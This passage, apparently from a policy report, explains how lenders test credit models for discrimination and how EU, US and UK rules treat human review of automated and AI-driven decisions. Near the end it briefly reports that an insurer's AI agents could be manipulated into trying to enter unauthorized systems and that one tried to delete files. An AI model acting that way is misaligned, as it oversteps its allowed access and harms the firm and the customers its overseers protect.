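To compare groups, a lender has to know who is in them. Outside mortgages, American lenders usually estimate race with the same method as the online platform described earlier, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census data on surnames with census data on where people live:

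$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{race}).$$

Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 40% are White, and Black Americans are twice as likely as White Americans to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying each share by the relative likelihood of living there gives $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ for Black and $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$ for White, so the probability that the applicant is Black is $1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4)$, or 75%.

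Wrong guesses about who belongs to which group can hide part of a gap. If 10% of the people the bank assigns to the first group belong to the second, and 20% of those it assigns to the second belong to the first, the approval rates in the opening example will appear to be 59% and 52%. The bank would then need about 790 applications per group instead of 385.

This assumes the mistakes are unrelated to creditworthiness. If BISG identifies Black applicants mostly in poor neighbourhoods and labels better-off Black applicants as White, it could exaggerate the gap instead. Coots and colleagues repeated their audit by assigning each borrower to the most likely group instead of weighting by probabilities, and got similar results, but a bias in the probabilities would affect both versions.

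Self-reported data would avoid the problem. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) write in *The Fair Lending Model* that American lenders could ask borrowers for their race, but the law would then require them to test for discrimination. Regulators also accept BISG, which gives lenders another reason not to ask. Since July 2026, banks in the EU have been allowed to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026). They must restrict access to the data, delete it after the test and document why they needed it.

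### Comparing approvals and prices

Lenders often begin with the adverse impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The opening example has a ratio of 50/60, or 0.83, so it passes.

The rule comes from American guidelines on hiring. Lenders have adopted it as a screening tool, but it has no special legal standing in lending, and courts and regulators also look at statistical significance, according to RiskTemplate's *Disparate Impact Testing for AI Lending Models* (2026), a vendor's guide. Another common convention compares refusal rates. RATA Associates' *Fair Lending Self-Assessment*, also from a vendor, recommends a closer look when a bank refuses one group twice as often as the comparison group, and treats a threefold difference as a serious flag. American examination procedures set no such cut-off.

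The two conventions can give different results for the same bank. If a bank approves 95% of one group and 85% of another, its adverse impact ratio of 0.89 passes easily, but it refuses the second group three times as often. Approval rates of 60% and 50% pass under both conventions.

A significance test would detect that gap with enough data, but with very large samples it also detects trivial gaps. With 200,000 applicants in each group, a difference between 60% and 59.5% is highly significant. Lenders therefore ask whether a gap is large enough to matter as well as whether it could be due to chance.

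Tests for bias in prices and credit scores often use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the groups pay 20% and 19% interest on average and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the result is 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it easier to compare gaps across products.

### Matching similar files

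When a bank has too few loans for a statistical model, examiners can compare files by hand. Under the OCC procedure, they sample refused applicants from a protected group and approved applicants from a comparison group, normally at least five refusals and 20 approvals. They set aside people who were clearly qualified or clearly unqualified, because discrimination is more likely among marginal applicants, whom a loan officer can choose to help.

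For each reason for refusal, the examiners find the refused applicant who came closest to qualifying. They then look for approved applicants who were no better qualified on that point. If they find any, they ask the bank for an explanation and check whether it applied the same reasoning to everyone else.

In one example from the handbook, a bank approves someone from the comparison group whose debt payments are 42% of income and refuses someone from the protected group at 46%. Each decision looks sound on its own, but the bank counted short-term overtime pay only for the first applicant. Counting it for both would have lowered the second applicant's ratio to 41%. A clear case like this counts as a potential violation even if the examiners have only two files.

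Matching finds inconsistent treatment, so it can't find bias in a formula the bank applies to everyone. Under the handbook, two applicants don't count as similar if a model scores them differently because their credit histories differ. For loans decided by a score, the handbook directs examiners to check what staff do before and after the model runs. Examiners might compare 50 refused applicants just below the cut-off with 50 approved applicants just above it, to see whether staff recorded incomes and offered help in the same way for both groups.

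### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender can challenge the formula itself by looking for a less discriminatory alternative. This can work because models that are equally accurate overall may be wrong about different people. Suppose two groups each have 500 applicants. One model wrongly refuses 20 good payers in the first group and 60 in the second, while another model wrongly refuses 40 in each. If their wrongful approvals are the same, the two models are equally accurate, but the gap in approval rates is 8 percentage points smaller with the second model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a developer can almost certainly find a model that discriminates less than its first.

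A search might go as follows:

1. The lender writes down what it needs from the model, such as a certain accuracy in predicting default, and how much accuracy it would give up.
2. It measures the approval and price gaps under the current model.
3. It trains alternatives by removing variables, changing the model's settings, retraining from different random starting points, or using a correction method such as adversarial debiasing.
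4. It discards the models that are not accurate enough and picks the one with the smallest gap from the rest.
5. It checks that model on applications it has not used so far.
6. It adopts the model, or records why it decided not to.

The first step can settle the outcome. Suppose the search produces these models:

| Model | AUC | Relative loss of AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.740 | – | 0.78 |
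| A | 0.739 | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| B | 0.736 | 0.5% | 0.86 |
| C | 0.722 | 2.4% | 0.93 |

A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy keeps the current model. One that accepts a 1% loss switches to B, and one that accepts a 2.5% loss can switch to C.

The fifth step matters because the model with the best result among many got it partly by chance. Suppose 100 alternative models all have a true approval gap of 10 percentage points, and each measurement has an independent error of about one point. The smallest measured gap will typically be about 7.5 points, although that model is no better than the others.

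Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) give an extreme example of this in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* If no two applicants are identical, a rule can approve exactly the people who repaid in an old dataset and everyone in a new one. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old dataset and shows no gap on the new one, but no bank could use it. They conclude that a court can't judge an alternative by its measured results alone and must also consider whether it is likely to work on future applicants. Accuracy is especially hard to check because a model with a smaller gap will usually approve people whom the bank used to refuse, and the bank has no repayment records for them.

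The lender also has to decide when to stop searching for a less discriminatory model. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) weigh the cost of training one more model against the expected reduction in the gap. Their method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that reduction, which a lender could show to a court. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each further model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. This applies only to repeating the same training procedure, so different variables or a different type of model might still help.

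### Do such alternatives exist at real lenders?

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes how examiners found bias at credit card lenders that a reviewer of single cases could not see. Black and Hispanic applicants had worse approval and pricing outcomes than White applicants, and the lenders' scoring models contributed to some of the differences. The examiners then used free debiasing software to build alternative models with the same type of algorithm. For most of the lenders' models, they found an alternative that seemed to reduce the gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well. The CFPB did not publish the size of the reductions. The examiners ordered the lenders to search for alternatives themselves and to document the business need for each model.

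A lender may not accept that an alternative model is good enough. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored Upstart, an American online lending company, from 2020 to 2024. It found no close proxies for protected characteristics among the model's variables, but found lower approval rates for Black applicants. It also identified an alternative that it thought would probably have been viable. Upstart had replaced the model by the time Relman Colfax finished the analysis, so the firm recommended applying the method to later versions.

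Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, according to Protect Borrowers (2024), but rejected the alternative because it thought the change would make the model less accurate. The two sides never agreed on how to decide whether two models perform comparably. Relman Colfax wanted the comparison to allow for uncertainty about how any model will perform. If AUC measurements typically vary by 0.005 from one sample to another, the difference between the current model and B in the table above could be due to chance. But the measured difference could also be smaller than the real loss in performance, so uncertainty alone doesn't show that B is good enough.

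### What lenders do in practice

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside specialists and regulators about fair-lending work in the United States. All the interviewees at lenders covered by fair-lending law described a team dedicated to this work. The more directly a model affected customers, the more thoroughly lenders tested it, and they gave approval and pricing models the closest attention. Staff also reviewed the variables in the models, and some sorted them into red, yellow and green lists. Comparing outcomes can't replace this review. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions, although one used gender and the other used information such as income and past taxes.

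Beyond that, lenders' practices varied widely. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those performing within 1–2% of the best. Most relied on drop-one analysis, removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. This works poorly with hundreds of overlapping variables, because the remaining ones can supply most of the information removed. A lawyer at another lender said the lender often didn't test ordinary credit models statistically, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change.

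Even if the fair-lending team finds a fairer model, executives can decide that it isn't worth the loss in performance. Several lenders allowed no loss at all. One outside specialist pointed out that the same firms might let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% through drift before retraining it. By that standard, they could have accepted model C.

Legal fears also limit the search. Many lenders worry that using data on race or sex while developing a model would count as disparate treatment, so they withhold the data, and sometimes the test results, from developers. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gave developers an automatic estimate of bias but capped the number of times they could run it, because someone who tried 150 versions could work out demographic information from the results. As a compromise, some lenders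 use demographic data only to choose among finished models. Black and colleagues think the legal risk is smaller than many lenders believe.

Interviewees said that regular examinations by supervisors drove this work much more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said their bank searched for alternatives mainly "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam." This makes sense because a refused applicant knows only their own case and may have no reason to suspect discrimination, whereas an examiner can ask for the whole portfolio without waiting for a complaint.

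Examinations had drawbacks too. Some lenders did just enough to satisfy the examiner, and most tested only for bias by race and sex because supervisors seemed content with that. The study may make the industry look better than it is, since participants had to agree to discuss sensitive work, and it included nobody from smaller lenders. The interviews took place before federal regulators retreated from disparate impact. Richard Andreano, a mortgage lawyer, told Bank Director that banks were generally keeping their fair-lending policies because states or a later administration might still act.

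### What the tests miss

Small groups are the hardest to test. With 100 applicants from each group, a bank has only about a 30% chance of detecting the gap between 60% and 50%. Adding unlimited applicants from the favoured group would raise that chance to only about 52% if the other group still had 100. Pooling several years of data helps, but it mixes decisions made under different policies.

Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. An engineer interviewed by Black and colleagues described a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups. If a bank ran 14 independent tests at the 5% level and there were no real gaps, it would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. A change that narrows the gap for one group can also widen it for another.

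Most tests also leave out people who never apply. Suppose 200 people in each of two groups want a loan, but the bank's staff or advertising discourage 80 people in the second group from applying. If the bank approves 60% of applicants in each group, 120 people in the first group get loans and only 72 in the second, but the adverse impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. The OCC handbook has separate procedures for marketing and for neighbourhoods that a bank avoids. It also suggests that examiners count some incomplete applications as refusals, since applicants who give up halfway are otherwise left out of the comparison.

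Finally, a lender may test its model and forget its reviewers. Suppose the model recommends approving 60 of every 100 applicants in both groups, so it passes. Reviewers then override it:

| Per 100 applicants | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends approval | 60 | 60 |
| Reviewers approve despite a recommendation to refuse | +5 | +1 |
| Reviewers refuse despite a recommendation to approve | −2 | −6 |
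| Final approvals | 63 | 55 |

The final gap is eight percentage points, and the human reviewers added all of it. A CFPB official quoted by NCRC, an American community investment group, said that tests should also cover cut-offs and other rules that lenders apply to a model's output. Lenders should test the final decisions as well. OCC examiners compare how often staff override the model in each direction for each group, and check whether they do so for similar applicants. They treat a large number of overrides with "other" as the recorded reason as a warning sign.

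### Using files to improve tests, and tests to choose files

Reviewers can use a statistical test to choose which files to read. If the gap is concentrated in one branch, or among applicants refused for insufficient income, they can read those files side by side instead of a random selection. The OCC also permits banks to review proposed refusals a second time when the applicant is from a protected group. In this second review, someone compares the application with approved ones from similar people instead of judging it alone. The bank must still apply the same standards to everyone.

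Reading files can also correct the test. Reviewers may discover that the data contain wrong incomes or omit a factor that the bank uses, and fixing this may shrink or widen the gap. But reviewers can easily find a plausible reason for almost any refusal, so the OCC tells examiners not to dismiss a statistical result merely because the files seem to explain it. Examiners should add a factor to the analysis only if it comes from the bank's policies and the bank used it systematically, then check whether the gap remains.

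A reviewer's discovery can also lead to a test. Suppose a loan officer notices that the system has recorded an applicant on parental leave as having no income. The officer can correct that file, and the bank can search its records for others like it. If it finds 300, 240 of them for women, it can recalculate the decisions using the salaries these applicants will return to. If 200 of the applicants would then qualify, the bank has found a faulty rule that it might never have noticed from its approval statistics, because 300 files would barely change the average in a large portfolio.

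## What do regulators require of human review, and how far do they rely on it?

The EU, the United States and Britain do not require a person to approve every consumer loan. EU and British law let customers ask for a human review after a computer has made an important decision about them. American federal law entitles refused applicants to the lender's reasons, but gives them no general right to a human review.

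### The European right to human intervention

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A bank can still automate such a decision if necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. For an online loan, the right therefore usually amounts to a review after a complaint. The man with the severance payment would have had to work out that the system had recorded him as having no income, and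 then ask for a review.

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for most consumer loans up to €100,000. If a lender's assessment involves any automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for an explanation and a human review, even if an employee took part in the original decision. The lender must also tell refused applicants about this right.

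### When a credit score counts as the decision

Banks often buy a score from a credit bureau and have an employee make the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score itself can count as the automated decision. The case began when a German lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from the credit bureau Schufa. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, Schufa described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

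The Court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, applicants could get no explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the bureau could refuse to explain on the grounds that it had made no decision.

The Court did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. It probably counts if the bank refuses 490 of every 500 applicants who score below a certain level, but probably not if employees look at payslips and savings and approve 200 of them. However, employees might investigate each case properly and still agree with the score 98% of the time, because it is usually right. The rate of agreement therefore can't show whether the score counts as the decision without evidence of what the employees did.

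### What a refused applicant can learn

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit information, rated her a poor risk. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the assessment had used and how, in terms she could understand, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her rights against Dun & Bradstreet's.

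The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. Take an applicant whose estimated default risk is 12% at a bank with a 10% cut-off. Suppose the bank uses logistic regression, and a late payment on the applicant's file adds 0.4 to the sum inside the formula. Without the late payment, the sum would be

$$\ln\frac{0.12}{0.88} - 0.4 = -2.39,$$

which corresponds to a risk of 8.4%. The bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if the late payment had not been on file. An applicant who had never paid late would know at once that the file was wrong.

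This kind of explanation covers only the data the model used, so it would not reveal what the form had left out, such as the severance payment. The British experiment on credit card refusals pointed to the same weakness.

### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and systems that assess companies are not in this category. The Act may therefore give customers less protection when a bank freezes their accounts than when it refuses them loans.

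The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Banks that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

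Even then, a person won't have to approve each loan. The Act requires human confirmation, by two people, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. It also does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a bank could train its staff about automation bias and let them reverse decisions without learning whether they reverse the right ones. In the European Commission's own experiment, participants knew which AI used sex and nationality but followed it as often as the other one, which suggests that awareness may not be enough. Besides human oversight, the Act requires developers to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

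### What separates a real review from a signature

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2018, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

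The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not convinced that the employees' involvement had been much more than symbolic.

Some signs of a token review are easy to find in a bank's records. A reviewer who handles 300 files in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, barely enough time to read a bank statement. A reviewer who sees only the score has nothing to compare it with. If staff need a manager's signature to override the system but not to agree with it, they have a reason to agree.

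The number of overrides is less informative, because it doesn't show how many were right. The legal tests mostly concern reviewers' powers and the steps they take, so a bank can pass the tests with reviewers who catch very few errors. To find out what its reviewers catch, the bank would have to plant errors or compare their overrides with later repayment.

### American lenders have to give reasons

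The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in American lending, and the CFPB's Regulation B sets out the details. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

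Some lenders choose their reasons for a refusal from a standard list. At Earnest, employees picked another reason when the true one was missing from their drop-down menu. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB said that a reason from its sample form is not good enough if it does not reflect the real reason for the refusal. *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), a vendor's guide, says lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons however complex their model is.

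Knowing the reasons for a refusal can help an applicant get an error corrected, even without a right to human review. An applicant who learns that a late payment caused the refusal can dispute the record with the credit bureau, which must investigate. But applicants can learn little about discrimination from the reasons. A woman who is refused for her short credit history can't tell from the letter whether the model gives history too much weight, or whether it refuses more women than men as a result.

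### Regulation B without disparate impact

Until July 2026, Regulation B allowed disparate impact challenges to such a model, even if the lender had not intended to discriminate. A practice with a legitimate business reason could still be illegal if a less discriminatory alternative existed.

The CFPB's amended rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, states that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, says it remains illegal to discriminate deliberately or to use a neutral factor as a proxy in order to help or harm a protected group. A lender that rewards long credit histories because they predict repayment would comply with the amended rule, even if it had found a fairer model that predicted just as well.

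The rule also makes it harder to challenge lenders for discouraging people from applying. It now covers only words and images aimed at possible applicants. Cooley explains that a decision about where to open branches or place advertisements won't count as discouragement by itself. People who are discouraged from applying never submit an application for a human to review.

The CFPB argues that Regulation B has to match the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), and that this matters more than lenders' and borrowers' reliance on the old interpretation. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which supports lawyers who represent consumers, disagrees. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that the Supreme Court had already recognised disparate impact in employment law when Congress passed ECOA, and that a Senate report said Congress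 wanted the same approach for credit. Regulators then accepted this reading for about 50 years. ECOA does not explicitly mention disparate impact, so it would be reasonable to ask the courts to settle the matter.

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued in May 2026 to have the rule struck down. It argues that the rule contradicts ECOA, that the CFPB did not properly analyse the costs or respond to comments, and that the bureau's acting director lacked the authority to issue it. The CFPB had allowed 32 days for comments and received more than 60,000. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have had to work under it. Courts may also reject the CFPB's interpretation in other cases, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision told judges to interpret laws themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

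### What still applies in the states

Lenders can still face disparate impact claims under other laws. The federal Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other home-related loans, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act allows such claims. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers' protection depends largely on the state they live in. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and says New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may be illegal there.

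| Law | Loans it covers | Can someone sue over disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA, as the CFPB now reads it | All credit | No |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other home-related loans | Yes |
| State lending and civil rights laws | Varies, often including cards and personal loans | In some states |

Some states have also passed AI laws, which differ on the same point. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Financial Services* (Stapleton and Bomberger, 2026) describes a Texas law that bans intentional discrimination by AI systems, but under which disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination when AI plays a substantial part in lending decisions. As passed, it also gave people who were refused a chance to appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Colorado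 later postponed the law's start. The law exempts banks from many of its requirements if they already follow equivalent rules.

A bank that lends nationwide may find it easier to keep testing all its models than to run a separate programme for each state. But interviewees in the previous section said that examinations, more than lawsuits, had led lenders to test. Cooley reports that the OCC has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations. These changes could weaken testing more than the change to Regulation B does.

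### Model-risk guidance that leaves out the newest models

American bank supervisors have long told banks to have someone independent check their models. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and a third regulator replaced their 2011 guidance. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version covers how banks develop, test, monitor and control models, including those they buy from suppliers. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it.

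The guidance covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. It excludes fixed rules not based on such theory, so a rule that rejects anyone without a current salary would probably fall outside it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-moving. If a bank used logistic regression to estimate the risk of default and a language model to summarise the applicant's documents, the guidance would cover only the regression, although a wrong summary could just as easily lead to a refusal.

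Regulators still expect banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need, according to a passage from the guidance quoted by Cutover, a software company. The regulators also said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI. By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, mostly to gather facts, Tolomia (2026) reported for the news site Quartz.

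### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, gives examiners a framework for looking at banks' use of AI in areas such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. Following an executive order from September 2026, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, though the term usually refers to a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. The OCC says it used AI to help prepare the document.

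The framework covers what a system may do, what happens if it goes wrong, what controls it has, who oversees it, how the bank would recover from a failure, and how the bank knows the controls still work. How closely a person should be involved depends most on what happens if the system goes wrong. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that the bank uses only internally (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*).

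According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework covers both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control. It describes human-on-the-loop control as active monitoring by someone with the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. The choice between them may depend on the consequences of a mistake, how independently the system acts, whether the bank can reverse the system's actions, and how many cases the system handles.

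"Practical ability" requires more than the authority to intervene. Suppose an agent blocks 2,000 cards a day, 100 of them by mistake, and the person monitoring it has time to review 80 of the blocks. If they choose cases at random, they will find about four of the mistakes. The other 96 or so customers will still be unable to use their cards unless they complain or an alert picks out the right cases.

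A bank with millions of decisions can't have someone read each one, which is an argument for monitoring. But a faulty rule also harms more people at that volume, which is an argument for closer review. The framework leaves banks to balance these considerations. It describes what a bank "may" do and creates no enforceable requirements, though Schroeder notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely.

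### The case for flexibility and the case against

The agencies say that detailed rules would burden banks without making them safer. The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of an effort to cut unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use it, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman*. The GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms, similarly asked international regulators not to turn their examples of good practice into detailed requirements, and welcomed their recognition that failing to adopt AI can also be a risk.

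The evidence on reviewers gives this position some support. At the American car lender, the machine outperformed the human underwriters, so requiring a person to approve every loan could have made decisions worse. Better models can also help people whom older scores underrate.

But a bank that chooses its own controls has little financial reason to look for wrongful rejections, because they don't show up in its losses. NCLC argues that borrowers need strong protection more than ever when lenders use opaque AI models to advertise, approve and price credit. A more practical objection, from the opinion article in American Banker, is that a bank may not be able to immediately name the individual, rather than the committee or department, responsible for each AI agent in its critical processes.

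Both sides can be right about different safeguards. It makes sense to let banks decide which loans a person should approve, because the best choice depends on the model and the reviewer. That doesn't justify dropping tests for gaps between groups. These tests don't slow down individual decisions, and they can find errors that a reviewer looking at one file at a time would miss.

### Britain relies on existing rules

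Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company no longer needs a contract, consent or special legal authority to make most significant decisions automatically. The limits are stricter if it uses sensitive data such as health records. Customers can still contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

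The Financial Conduct Authority doesn't plan any rules specifically for AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. It expects firms to manage AI under the rules they already follow and to be able to show how they do it. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its trials with firms. Another existing regime makes senior managers at British banks personally accountable for the areas they run, which comes close to answering American Banker's question.

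### Why officials doubt the human in the loop

In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that human-in-the-loop control was breaking down as firms used more AI, according to *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down* (Jakubowski, 2026). By May, executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, were making a similar point. They thought it more important to keep someone accountable overall than to have a human in the loop, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

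In the June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do "is unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated ways of governing them may be needed. She was talking about agents that trade in financial markets or shop and pay for customers. Her argument applies less well to a mortgage refusal, because the bank has days to decide and can afford to pay someone to read the file.

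Agents are hard for people to review partly because they take so many steps. In its June draft guidance, the FSB pointed out that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. If a person needed ten seconds to check each step, a 300-step task would take 50 minutes to review, and the bank might as well do the task by hand.

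### Reviewing rules instead of cases

The draft favoured a "human-in-command" approach for agents, in which people set limits on what an agent may do but don't approve each decision. The FSB expected other AI systems to monitor agents as banks use more of them, and to alert a person when something looks wrong.

One large bank in the draft keeps people closely involved without making them read every case. Its fraud systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day. An AI agent proposes new fraud detection rules, and analysts approve each one before it takes effect. The agent helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year. The Asian Banker does not report how many honest customers the rules blocked or how much of the fall was due to the agent.

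Reviewing a rule can reveal problems that don't show up in single cases. Suppose a proposed rule would wrongly block 0.1% of 5 million payments a month. An investigator who reviewed the blocked payments one by one would see what looked like unrelated mistakes. An analyst who tested the rule on last month's payments before approving it could see that it would have blocked 5,000 legitimate payments, and check whether most came from customers who send money to family abroad. But an analyst who looked only at fraud losses would probably consider the rule a success.

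Having AI monitor other AI is harder to assess. The international body for securities regulators has reported that some of its members are experimenting with this. An AI monitor can look at far more steps than a person can, but one built on the same model as the agent might share the agent's mistakes, as the AI judges described earlier did, and therefore miss them.

Other officials treat human review as one control among several. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that in June an industry group that advises the Bank listed human review alongside deliberate attempts to make a system fail and records that an auditor can check. In its draft, the FSB also said that its members' financial institutions could train all staff to recognise automation bias, and that a bank's board might ban fully automated decisions in critical areas.

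### The FSB asks for more human approval

After consulting on the draft, the FSB moved partly back towards human approval. In its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, it calls for closer human oversight of higher-risk uses and says firms should define when an agent must get a person's permission, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", warning that they don't reason like people and may pursue a goal in unexpected ways.

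DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the final report that shows why a bank might want such a limit. When a large life insurer tested its agents, people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorized systems, and one agent tried to delete files. The report also warns that staff may lose skills as they hand over more work, which would leave fewer people able to judge an agent's request for approval.

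The guidance is voluntary. When the FSB (2026) published the draft, it said that it did not intend to set an international standard, and the final version keeps that position. Banks can therefore choose when to require human approval, and their choice will determine whom it protects. For agents that make payments, the draft had suggested human approval above a certain amount. If a bank set that amount at €10,000, it would protect itself against large losses, but an agent could still stop a tenant's €700 rent payment without human approval.

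The trigger for human review could instead be a decision's effect on the customer. For example, Bank of America could have let its fraud filter keep flagging suspicious claims, but required an investigator to review the evidence and approve any freeze before it cut someone off from their unemployment benefits.
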